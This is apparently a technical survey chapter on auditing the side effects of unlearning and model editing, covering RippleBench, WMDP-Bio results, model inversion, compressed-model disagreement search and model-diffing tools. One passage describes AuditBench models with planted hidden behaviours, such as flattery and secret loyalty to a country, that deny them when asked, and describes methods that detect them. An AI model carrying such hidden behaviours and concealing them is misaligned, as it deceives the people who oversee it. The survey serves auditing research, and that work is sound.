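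## Generating test questions around the removed topic: RippleBench

An auditor who knows what topic a developer removed can start there and test topics progressively further away, rather than rely on a general set of prompts that might miss the subject. *RippleBench* automates this with Wikipedia and a language model. It finds articles at increasing distances from the removed topic, writes multiple-choice questions about them, and plots the audited model's loss of accuracy against distance.

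### The earlier benchmark for edits

The word "ripple" comes from research on model editing. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out that one new fact usually implies others. A model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also conclude that he is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests about 5,000 edits against six criteria. Four concern consequences that should follow from an edit, such as the new fact also holding under the subject's other names. The other two concern facts that should not change. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not erase his existing siblings or change his mother. The editing methods they tested were good at changing a single fact but often failed to update the other facts it implied.

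RippleEdits is hard to reuse in an audit. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules and question templates by hand for each type of relation, so the benchmark covers a fixed list of relations, and it tests facts at most two links from the edited one. It also cannot detect a loss that spreads between topics with no formal relation, such as two researchers whose names tend to appear together. *RippleBench* drops the logical rules and counts any unintended change in related knowledge as a ripple effect.

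### How the pipeline writes its questions

The researchers started from WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 bioweapons questions in the WMDP benchmark. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 name the topic of each question. For example, it assigned a question about the production of anthrax toxin to *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that produces it. This gave 584 distinct starting topics.

WikiRAG, a search system that the researchers built and released, then finds the neighbours of each starting topic. Like the prompt clustering of Pope and colleagues, it represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. WikiRAG stores an embedding for every article in the English Wikipedia and returns the 1,000 articles closest to each topic. For influenza B virus, the first ten or so include influenza A. Viral pneumonia appears between about the 10th and the 50th, rhinovirus between the 50th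 and 100th, and herd immunity between the 250th and 500th. Later results have little to do with influenza and include Berkeley DB, a database program. Ambiguous names bring in unrelated articles much earlier. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide, is an album of the same name.

Claude then extracts facts from each article and writes five questions based on them, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The finished biology benchmark has 352,961 questions.

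### From accuracy to a ripple curve

Let $U(\theta,c)$ be the score of a model $\theta$ on questions about a concept $c$, here the share of correct answers. For an original model $\theta$ and a modified model $\theta'$, the knowledge-delta works like the collateral effect $C(D)$ with its sign reversed, so a loss is positive:

$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c).$$

The semantic distance $d$ can be any non-negative measure of how far apart two concepts are, and it need not be symmetric. If distance means position in the search results, article B can be third in the results for article A while A is only fortieth in the results for B. RippleBench uses both position and cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent the two articles.

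The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average knowledge-delta over all the concepts $c'$ at that distance from the target $c$:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\,c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\big].$$

Plotted for every $x$, it forms the ripple curve. Here is an illustration with invented accuracies, for a model that has unlearned influenza B virus:

| Position in search results | Example article | Original model | Modified model | Knowledge-delta |
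|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Influenza A virus | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
| 75 | Rhinovirus | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 600 | Berkeley DB | 74% | 73% | 1 point |

The curve falls from 24 to 9 to 1. Some of the loss at position 5 may be intended or unavoidable. The researchers suggest only that the loss should be large near the target and small far from it, and they let users of the tool decide what shape the curve should have in between.

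Both models have to answer the same questions, because questions at some distances from the removed topic are harder than those at others. This is why the published curves for different methods all rise and fall at the same distances.

### Eight methods on one model

*RippleBench* tests existing unlearned models from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. For that paper, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct and released eight checkpoints for each method. They trained on 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set, which consists of biology papers, and used passages from Wikitext as the retain set. The WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores below come from their paper and are for the best checkpoint of each method. The last column describes *RippleBench*'s own results, which it presents as curves.

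| Method | How it removes knowledge | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Ripple curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 70% | 64% | High and steady |
| GradDiff | Raises error on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set | 25% | 52% | Steep drop at all distances |
| TAR | Trains against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model | 28% | 54% | Steep drop at all distances |
| RMU | Misdirects activations on hazardous text | 26% | 59% | Drop near the target, then recovery |
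| RepNoise | Makes those activations resemble random noise | 29% | 59% | Drop near the target, then recovery |
| RMU+LAT | Adds attacks on the activations to RMU's training | 32% | 60% | Moderate drop, then recovery |
| ELM | Imitates a model ignorant of the subject | 24% | 59% | Drop, then smooth recovery |
| RR | Redirects activations to unrelated ones | 26% | 61% | Moderate drop, near the original far away |
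| PB&J | Projects activations so as to erase the subject | 31% | 63% | Moderate drop, near the original far away |

GradDiff and TAR fell more than 25% below the original model on the removed topics, and their losses were still measurable well beyond position 50. Methods that caused larger losses near the target generally also caused larger losses far from it. The results also depend on when training stops, and an auditor sees only the checkpoint that the developer chose to release. ELM's accuracy near the target dropped sharply at early checkpoints and then partly recovered, while RMU's fell steadily.

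The far end of these curves probably overstates how far the damage spreads. All 584 topics were targets at once, and an article can be distant from one target and close to another. The benchmark counts such an article at every distance where it appears, about eight distances per question. A loss on rhinovirus questions can therefore count at position 400 because rhinovirus is that far from anthrax, even if the actual cause is that rhinovirus is right next to a removed virus. The researchers say they could have counted each article only at its smallest distance but preferred simplicity. The smallest distance seems the better choice for an intervention with many targets.

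They also repeated part of the study on other models, testing ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. The curves were nearly identical to those for Llama, and they conclude that the ripple effect depends on the method rather than the model. If that held generally, an auditor who knew the method could predict the damage from a published curve. But *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which separately measures how strongly an update acts on the target, on adjacent material and on generic text, found that RMU's effect varied between models. RMU did almost nothing to Qwen3-32B. It acted slightly more on the target than on adjacent material in the Llama models, and at least as strongly on adjacent material as on the target in Zephyr-7B. The two studies measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, results for two methods are weak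 evidence for a rule about all eight, and an auditor should test the actual model.

### Why MMLU shows so little

*ICCU* (2026) describes MMLU as having roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Very few of them concern topics close to bioweapons, and researchers mostly report a single average. Suppose that 1% of an exam's questions were as close to the target as the influenza A row in the invented example, 4% were as close as the rhinovirus row, and 95% were as far away as the Berkeley DB row. The average score would fall by about 1.6 points, although the model had lost 24 points on the questions closest to the target.

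Something like this happened to Zephyr-7B. With 57 subjects counted equally, its fall of 29.5 points in virology would lower the average by only half a point. *The WMDP Benchmark* also reports a sharp drop in its score in computer security, the subject closest to the hacking knowledge that CUT also removed. The retain set also protects generic text, so a test of generic knowledge covers what the developer has already tried to preserve. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports a change of 7.05% on the target, 6.04% on adjacent content and 0.24% on generic text. Comparing only the target and generic text would make RMU look precise, but its effect on adjacent content was almost as large as its effect on the target.

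*RippleBench* describes the MMLU losses of all eight methods as minimal, which understates the 12 points lost by GradDiff and the 10 lost by TAR. Che and colleagues note that both models often struggled with basic fluency, so a ripple curve isn't needed to show that they are broken. The curve is more useful for the other six, which lost between one and five points on MMLU and could seem nearly undamaged.

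### A low score on the target questions can mislead too

Accuracy was far lower on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on the benchmark's new questions about the same topics or their nearest neighbours. *RippleBench* takes this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concepts largely intact. On this reading, an evaluator who looks only at WMDP would believe a model had forgotten a subject when it had forgotten only "the exact items used during training."

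The gap is real, but this explanation fits the evidence poorly. Che and colleagues trained on biology papers, not on the WMDP questions. There is also some evidence that forgetting extends to unseen questions of the same kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as badly on those as on the published ones.

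A difference in content is a more likely cause. The benchmark's questions are new ones drawn from encyclopaedia articles, not rewordings of the WMDP items, which experts wrote from the same kind of papers that make up the forget set. The retain set came from Wikipedia. Training therefore pushed these models to lose what is in the papers and keep their responses to Wikipedia text, and they did roughly that. For a developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge but keep ordinary facts about anthrax, part of the gap is a desired result.

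The position of the right answers also complicates the comparison. Claude put the correct option at C in 44.1% of the generated questions and at A in only 10.2%. A model that always chose C would score 44%, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers reply that the bias cannot affect a knowledge-delta, since both models answer the same questions. That holds as long as the two models favour the same letters when they guess, but unlearning could well change which letters a model favours. Shuffling the options would easily remove this problem.

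The researchers also argue that the gap is not an artefact of the benchmark, because human testers found no decline in question quality with distance. But the testers compared generated questions only with each other, not with WMDP items. The gap also shrinks considerably when the researchers plot the curves by cosine similarity instead of position.

The practical warning still holds, because other studies reach it with different methods. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports on unlearning the Challenger disaster in a small Llama model. On an older test, the model seemed to have forgotten the disaster and kept its other knowledge. A broader set of questions showed that it had forgotten much less, and in some cases nothing. Che and colleagues attacked their unlearned models by altering the weights or activations. Under the most effective such attack, models from seven of the eight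 unlearning methods scored between 57% and 71% on WMDP-Bio, against 70% for the original model. So a score near 25% shows that the model does not pick the right option when asked in the usual way, but it is little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### What the human testers checked

The researchers paid 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check each stage of the pipeline, and collected more than 5,200 responses. Many of the biology topics were too specialised for the workers, so they saw only questions that Claude had rated easy and a parallel set built from 100 school topics such as photosynthesis.

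On the biology set, workers matched a WMDP question to its extracted topic 95.8% of the time and an article to its title 85.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They answered 75.8% of the generated questions correctly with the extracted facts and 47.6% without them, so the facts contain the answers. Some of the errors workers made with the facts are surely due to carelessness, since each task paid only five cents, but some of the questions may be unclear.

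WikiRAG's distance scale matched human judgments only roughly. Workers judged which of two articles was closer to a topic. They agreed with WikiRAG in 85 to 97% of cases when one article came from the top ten and the other from far away, but in only about 50% when both were distant. An auditor should therefore compare broad bands of distance and ignore differences between neighbouring positions.

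None of this tests the hard questions, which are closest to specialist knowledge. At least two experts checked every WMDP question. The filter on the generated questions removed only 0.3% of them.

### Knowing where to start

The method depends on knowing what the developer removed. In this study the starting topics came from WMDP-Bio, whose questions come from the same papers as the forget set. An outside auditor will seldom know this much. The auditor could find the damage to virology from a statement such as "we removed hazardous biology", but not from one as vague as "we improved safety".

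An auditor in that position could run the pipeline from many subjects at once. *PreUnlearn* (2026) does something similar for developers before they commit to a removal. It unlearns one domain at a time and scores each resulting model on a shared set of passages from all the domains. For an auditor, starting from many subjects would make the test much larger and leave fewer questions near any single target.

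Knowing exactly what was edited may not be enough to find the side effects. The ten factual edits that Pope and colleagues audited changed how a model described film actors. A search outwards from Abel Seyler, the theatre director in one of those edits, would probably find other theatre people and might eventually reach film actors. But the questions would test facts from the articles it found, and the edited model could answer many of them correctly while still describing the actors as dissidents whenever it wrote freely.

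Relying on Wikipedia also limits what the questions can test. Wikipedia covers facts about named things fairly well, but not practical skills such as writing code or translating a contract, or the laboratory know-how that biologists pass on in person. Claude narrows the coverage further by choosing which facts to ask about. The researchers respond that every part can be replaced, so textbooks could stand in for Wikipedia and another model could write the questions. An auditor who replaces a part would need to validate the new version.

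### Distance in text and distance inside the model

WikiRAG computes distances with a separate embedding model, so they don't depend on the audited model. Subjects that are far apart in an encyclopaedia can still share weights in the audited model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, studied such cases with a graph of facts built from Wikidata-style triples, each linking a subject to an object. They report that edits disturb facts with similar embeddings more than other facts, even when the facts are unrelated, and that a leading editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

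Their detailed results are less clear-cut than that summary. After 50 randomly chosen edits with ROME, the model's prediction error rose slightly more on facts two links from an edit than on facts one link away. On facts with no connection to any edit, the rise was still 72% as large. Reordering the facts by similarity made the damage look almost equal at every distance. The 50 edits had probably damaged the model so widely that no measure of distance would be very informative.

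For milder interventions, closeness in the model's internal representations does seem to matter. *What Should LLMs Forget* found larger losses on retained examples whose representations were nearer to those of the forget set. An auditor with the original model's weights could run the Wikipedia articles through that model and sort them by its activations. Gradient similarity is another possible measure. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used it to study how an edit spreads to associated facts, by comparing the weight changes that the edited fact and an associated fact would each require.

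In an early workshop version of *RippleBench*, the results followed the yes-or-no label "is this a WMDP topic" more closely than any continuous distance, and the paper called for a distance that matches how models behave. The later version, with about seven times as many questions, reports a smoother decline. A poor distance puts a loss at the wrong place on the curve but doesn't hide it. The audit misses damage only when the search never retrieves the affected article.

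### What multiple choice leaves out

Software usually scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options and taking the highest as its answer, so the model never has to write a sentence. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes this method for WMDP. A model unlearned with GradDiff still scored 52% on MMLU, which suggests only moderate damage, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades written conversation out of 10, fell from 7.8 to 1.3.

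The score also doesn't measure refusals or honesty, so "I don't know" and a confident made-up answer both get zero. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined answers that unlearned models got right again after further training. Only 40 to 47% looked like genuine knowledge, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Unlearning had also sharply reduced refusals, which WMDP accuracy did not show.

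The definitions in *RippleBench* allow a remedy, because $U$ can be any score. The paper suggests unit tests for code and numerical closeness for mathematics, but its experiments use only multiple choice. With a refusal classifier as $U$ and free-text questions instead of multiple choice, the same pipeline would measure how far new refusals spread from the removed topic. In biology, these refusals could matter as much to users as lost accuracy, because a model may pick the right option about a vaccine but refuse to explain how the vaccine works.

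## Recovering test inputs from the model itself

Questions generated from Wikipedia can test only what Wikipedia covers, and the auditor has to know which topic to start from. An auditor who has a model's weights may also be able to recover test inputs from them, because training leaves traces of the data in the weights. Model inversion uses these traces by optimising inputs until the model responds to them as it does to its training data. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and most measurements of how well it works come from those classifiers. For language models, the nearest equivalents are text that the audited model writes and text that reveals differences between two models.

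### From noise to an image

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced a method called DeepInversion. It starts from an image of random noise, $\hat{x}$, and a wanted class $y$, such as "volcano". The network's weights stay fixed. The procedure works out how each pixel affects a loss, nudges all the pixels in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. The loss is

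$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y)+a_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x})+a_2\,\|\hat{x}\|_2+a_3\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error, which is low when the network confidently assigns the image to the target class. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x})$, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and the norm $\|\hat{x}\|_2$ penalises extreme pixel values. Together they are a crude prior for what a natural picture looks like. The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ weight the added terms. An earlier program, DeepDream, used only the classification error, the total variation and the norm. The network classified its pictures as intended, but they didn't look much like photographs.

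The last term made the difference. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training and keep a running average of their mean and variance. These averages stay in the published model. They amount to a rough statistical summary of the training images at every layer, and DeepInversion compares the synthetic images with it:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})=\sum_l\|\mu_l(\hat{x})-\hat{\mu}_l\|_2+\sum_l\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\hat{\sigma}_l^2\|_2.$$

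Here $\hat{\mu}_l$ and $\hat{\sigma}_l^2$ are the stored mean and variance for layer $l$, and $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the same quantities for a batch of synthetic images. The term is small when each layer's activations have about the same mean and variance on the synthetic images as they did on the training images.

Yin and colleagues wanted the images for distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate an existing "teacher". They found that DeepInversion produced too many similar images, so they added an adaptive variant with one more term:

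$$a_4\,\big(1-\mathrm{JS}(p_T(\hat{x}),\,p_S(\hat{x}))\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the teacher's output $p_T$ and the student's output $p_S$ agree, so the term rewards disagreement. Because the classification term still applies to the teacher, the result is an image that the teacher classifies correctly and the student gets wrong.

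This variant requires the weights of both models, so it would suit an auditor who has the original and the modified version. With the original as teacher and the modified model as student, it would generate images of things that only the original recognises, and the auditor would not have to guess beforehand what those things are. Swapping the roles would generate images of things that only the modified model recognises. If the developer had removed a class on purpose, the auditor would exclude it from the search so that it didn't dominate the results. This use is an extrapolation, since Yin and colleagues used the variant to train and prune networks, not to audit them.

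### How well the images stand in for real ones

One way to test the images is to check whether other networks classify them correctly. Yin and colleagues inverted ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and ran the resulting images through four other ImageNet networks. These networks assigned the intended class to between 80.1% and 94.4% of the images, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% of images made with DeepDream. The images from the inversion therefore contain more than features specific to ResNet-50.

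The inverted images are also too easy to classify. ResNet-18, a smaller network, classifies 94.4% of them correctly, but only 69.8% of real ImageNet photographs. A modified model could get noticeably worse at difficult photographs and still recognise almost every inverted image.

A harder test is to train a new classifier on synthetic images and measure its accuracy on real ones. In distillation on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a student trained on DeepInversion images reached 84.2% on real test images. The adaptive variant raised this to 90.8%, close to the teacher's 92.3%. On ImageNet, a student reached 68.0% when trained on 140,000 synthetic images and 76.1% when trained on 215,000 real ImageNet photographs.

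In the same experiment, the student reached 72.3% with 127,000 unlabeled photographs from MS COCO, a public collection assembled for other purposes. This was better than its result with images recovered from the model. A longer training run with extra techniques raised the student's score with inverted images to 73.8%, but the researchers report no such run for MS COCO. An auditor should probably start with public images when roughly the right kind are available. The case for inversion is stronger when no such images exist, as with a private collection of medical scans.

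Distillation also makes synthetic images seem more useful than they are, because the teacher supplies its full set of probabilities for each one. *NaturalInversion* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) removed that help by training new classifiers on only synthetic images and class labels, then testing them on real pictures. Unlike DeepInversion, it uses a small generator network to generate each batch of images, and the optimisation adjusts mainly the generator instead of the pixels. It starts a new generator for every batch to keep the images varied, and mixes in patterns from the original classifier's layers. The table gives accuracy on real test images for a ResNet-18. The synthetic images came from a larger network, ResNet-34, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

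| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.2% | 76.9% |
| NaturalInversion | 88.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepInversion | 72.1% | 45.2% |

By this measure, even the better method loses seven points with ten classes and nearly twelve with a hundred. These losses are larger than many of the side effects an auditor might look for, but the comparison is indirect because training a classifier requires more from a set of images than testing one does.

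DeepInversion depends on stored batch statistics, which the transformer networks now common in vision usually lack. It is also slow. Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 GPU-hours to make 215,000 images, or about 260 GPU-hours with a faster scheme. Two methods from 2026, both described below, sample points directly in the space of a network's internal features instead of generating images.

### Searching for inputs on which two models disagree

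Developers often compress a model to run on a phone, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. They want its behaviour to stay the same, so every disagreement with the original is a side effect. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, 2021) built DFLARE, a search tool that finds such disagreements using only the two models' outputs.

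DFLARE starts from a real test image that both models label the same way. At each step it makes one change, such as adding noise, blurring the image or altering random pixels, and gives the result to both models. If the labels differ, the search is over. If not, DFLARE keeps the new image whenever it scores at least as high as the best one so far on

$$H(x)=\frac{|p_f(x)-p_g(x)|}{\delta}+O(x),$$

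where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to their shared top label. $O(x)$ is 1 if the pair of outputs is unlike any the search has already produced, and 0 otherwise. Because δ is only 0.001, novelty matters mainly when two images produce almost the same gap. DFLARE also learns which kinds of change have raised the score and uses those more often.

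Tian and colleagues tested a method that alters images until a model and its compressed version label them differently. On 21 pairs of models, with 500 starting images for each pair, it found a disagreement from every starting image, after 25 queries and half a second on average. In one case, the original model labelled an altered picture "great white shark" and the compressed model labelled it "marimba". Attacks designed to fool only the original model rarely caused disagreements, with fewer than 19 of 10,000 images doing so on average.

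DFLARE needs real images to start from. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement only in part, because its generator learns from the test set of the models under comparison. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image, and a genetic algorithm then searches for lists whose images make the two models disagree. One score measures how far apart the models' outputs are, with a bonus of 1 if the labels differ, and another is higher for images unlike those already found. In tests on eight pairs of classifiers, DiffGAN produced about four times as many disagreements as an earlier method with the same budget, and more of its images were valid. Of the methods here, only adaptive DeepInversion could search for disagreements without any real images.

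### Is the removed class gone or only suppressed?

An image classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into features, a list of numbers describing it, and its final layer turns those features into a score for each class. An unlearning method can stop a model from naming a class by changing the final layer while leaving the features largely intact. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test for this shallow removal. They generate synthetic points in feature space using only the unlearned model and the identity of the removed class. Keeping the earlier layers frozen, they use these points to lightly adjust the final layer, then check whether the model recognises the class again. They use real images only for this final check.

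They applied the test to ten unlearning methods. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for four of them, averaged over the choice of removed class, and for a control model never trained on that class.

| Model | Removed class, before | Removed class, after | Kept classes, before | Kept classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
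| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 88.6% | 86.3% |

The control model, which had never seen the class, still recognised 33% of its images after the adjustment, because features learned from nine classes are often good enough to separate a tenth class. Only recovery above that level suggests that something of the removed class survived. DELETE and Bad Teacher exceeded it by more than 60 points, so their removal was shallow, even though their accuracy on the removed class had been at or near zero before the adjustment.

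The table also shows side effects on the kept classes, where the original model scored 94.7%. Negative Gradient+ resisted recovery best but lowered accuracy on those classes by about six points. SCRUB resisted recovery nearly as well as retraining, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did worse on both measures on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the kept classes fell from 80.0% to 71.1% and accuracy on the removed class recovered to 75.0%, well above the control's 46.7%.

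A negative result from this test proves little. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once with DELETE, their synthetic probes recovered none of them, but a comparison method that uses a few real images of the removed classes brought accuracy on them back to 39.0%. With ten classes removed, the synthetic probes recovered 16.5%. The researchers attribute this odd pattern to the difficulty of assigning probes to several missing classes, and call the multi-class version of the test "a more fragile diagnostic".

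Like the deletion checks discussed earlier, the test measures whether a model has failed to forget. An auditor might adapt it to side effects by checking whether an accidentally damaged class still has usable features, in which case a small repair could restore it. This adaptation was not tested in the experiments.

### Text instead of pixels

DeepInversion does not transfer to language models. It constructs an input through many small adjustments, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no small step from the word "virus" to the word "vaccine". It also relies on average activations stored during training, which language models don't keep because they normalise activations afresh for each input. However, a language model can generate its own test inputs.

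*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiForget, a method in which a model writes the forget set for its own unlearning. The model first lists people, objects or concepts in the domain, such as the world of Harry Potter. It then writes questions, answers and passages about each one at varying levels of randomness. A later stage uses adversarial prompts and a memorisation test to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss. The process stops when new text no longer adds much variety. Generating the Harry Potter set took about five hours on one H100 processor.

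The procedure was meant to supply developers with training data, but an auditor could also use it to write tests. The original model would write about a subject, then the original and modified models would both answer questions about it. Any errors in the original's text matter less when the aim is to find out what changed, since the auditor can compare the two models' answers without knowing which is right.

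Xu and colleagues report that their generated Harry Potter text was more varied than the novels and more relevant to the domain. They measured relevance as the distance on a two-dimensional map between a sample of the text and the domain's keyword, which was 14.9 for the generated text and 36.4 for the novels. The relevance claim deserves some suspicion, because a measure that rates the novels as less relevant to Harry Potter than a model's text about them probably favours text that keeps mentioning the subject by name. The unlearning results are better evidence of relevance. With RMU, the generated biology text lowered a Llama 3 model's score on the WMDP bioweapons questions from 71.1% to 26.5%, slightly further than the official forget set did (28.4%). The model's own text therefore covered enough of the subject to suppress answers to expert-written questions.

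Text can also show directly where two models part ways. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, do this with a method they call adversarial decoding. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit, and sampling from the high scorers. Adversarial decoding compares the fine-tuned model's logits with those of a reference model and amplifies the difference. In a simple form of this idea, the adjusted score of a token $w$ is

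$$s(w)=\ell_{\text{modified}}(w)+\lambda\,\big(\ell_{\text{modified}}(w)-\ell_{\text{reference}}(w)\big),$$

where a larger λ exaggerates whatever fine-tuning has made more likely. Tokens that were too improbable to appear in normal use can then surface in the text. Naphade and colleagues call the method black-box because it does not use the weights, but it does need the scores, which many commercial services do not provide in full. A later section covers comparisons of token probabilities on ordinary text.

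Their other method works on the weights. It subtracts each original weight matrix from the modified one and uses singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength:

$$W_{\text{modified}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}\approx\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

Keeping only the strongest pattern isolates the main effect of the fine-tuning, which then shows up more clearly in what the model writes.

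Naphade and colleagues scored both methods on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and the models do not admit to them when asked. The weight method improved substantially on earlier techniques for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. Its success therefore came on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had already found easier to audit. Adversarial decoding matched the weight method's performance and also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference.

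These results are encouraging but indirect evidence about side effects. A planted behaviour is the main thing that fine-tuning changed, so it makes sense to look for it in the strongest pattern in the weights. A side effect may be a minor change, which would be lost if the auditor kept only the strongest pattern. Adversarial decoding is instead biased towards text that the modified model has become more likely to write. To look for lost knowledge, an auditor would have to swap the roles of the two models and amplify text that the original is more likely to write.

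### What these inputs miss

Inversion favours typical examples over rare ones, and this has been measured for images. Kim and colleagues computed recall, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variety in the real pictures the synthetic ones cover. DeepInversion scored 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.012 on CIFAR-100. NaturalInversion reached 0.28 and 0.29, and a generator trained on the real images reached 0.44 and 0.40. This is largely because the loss pushes each image towards what the classifier labels most confidently, and matches averages that don't describe individual pictures. Yin and colleagues noticed that their images kept the key features of an object but simplified the background, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean. If a modified model could no longer recognise dogs in snow, dog images produced by inversion would probably not reveal it. The same bias seems likely in text that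 a model writes about a subject, but this has not been shown. BiForget's high variety score means that its passages differ from one another, but they may still leave out obscure facts.

A damaged model may be unable to write questions about what it has lost. The unlearned Zephyr model from the first section might respond to a request for a virology exam with a few vague questions, then answer them adequately. This too is an argument, with some indirect support from BiForget. The Llama 3 model knew less about cybersecurity than about biology, scoring 47.2% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. The text it wrote about cybersecurity also made a weaker forget set. Unlearning with ELM on that text left the score at 33.9%, compared with 27.1% for the official set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak knowledge. But losing knowledge of a subject is different from never having known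 it well, and the results of Dehghani and colleagues suggest that lost material is sometimes only suppressed. The safe course is to have the original model write the probes. An auditor who has only the modified model has no good way to get equivalent probes from it.

Optimised inputs can also reveal disagreements that no user would ever encounter. For three of the pairs that Tian and colleagues tested, the original and compressed models disagreed on at most 0.62% of the real test images, yet DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image. Blur and noise do occur in real photographs, but if a search always succeeds, its success can't show whether a model is badly damaged or a nearly perfect copy.

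The number of queries the search needs may be more informative. Pruning one classifier, which means deleting its less important weights, raised its accuracy from 89.4% to 89.9%, while storing the weights with fewer bits lowered it to 88.9%. But DFLARE needed only 4.7 queries on average to find an input on which the pruned version and the original disagreed, compared with 10.2 for the lower-precision version, so pruning had probably changed the classifier's behaviour more. An auditor who reports individual disagreements should still check how often similar ones occur on real inputs. The same applies to adversarial decoding, which is designed to bring up words that the model would hardly ever produce in normal use.

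The last problem arises when the developer has used synthetic data too. Some unlearning methods are "retain-free", meaning they protect the remaining abilities without access to the retain set. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical distribution to the features of each class while the real data are still available. Later, when a class must be removed, it samples artificial features for the other classes and trains the final layer to keep classifying them correctly. Developers have good reason to adopt this method. After 20 classes were removed one after another from a vision transformer, it scored 0.797 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention that runs from 0 to 1. The method that did best when all the classes were removed at once fell to 0.048.

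An auditor who samples features in a similar way would be testing the model on material close to what it had already been trained on. The model could pass these probes and still fail on real images. None of the experiments here measured this directly, but a result from Yin and colleagues makes it plausible. They trained an ImageNet classifier to recognise 200 bird species, replaying images of the old classes to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on real ImageNet photographs ended at 65.5% with inverted images and 68.1% with the same number of real ones. A test made of more inverted images might well miss this shortfall. Replaying inverted images also seemed to protect less well when the old and new classes were similar, which is where side effects are most likely. To guard against this, the auditor could include some public photographs or text that neither model generated.

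## Comparing internal features on public text: MNEME

An auditor who has the weights of both models can also run the same public text through each and compare their activations, without having either model generate text. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a tool that turns differences in activations into a list of subjects and behaviours that an intervention probably affected. It uses no forget set or tuning data, and the auditor doesn't have to specify which subjects to check. Such a tool would supply the starting topics that *RippleBench* needs. The published accuracy figures reach 98%, but most of them measure less than they seem to.

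### One neuron, several concepts

A neuron here is one of the numbers in a layer's activations. A layer in a model with seven or eight billion weights has roughly 4,000 neurons, but the model has to represent far more concepts than that. It represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few concepts matter at any moment. Since a single neuron is part of many patterns, it responds to unrelated concepts.

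Two neurons can represent three concepts if, for example, chemistry is the direction (1, 0), law is (−0.5, 0.87) and religion is (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first neuron, so its value alone reveals little about which are present. An activation of (−1, 1.74) can be explained exactly by law at strength 2 or by a mixture of chemistry at 1, law at 3 and religion at 1, but the explanation that uses the fewest concepts is law alone.

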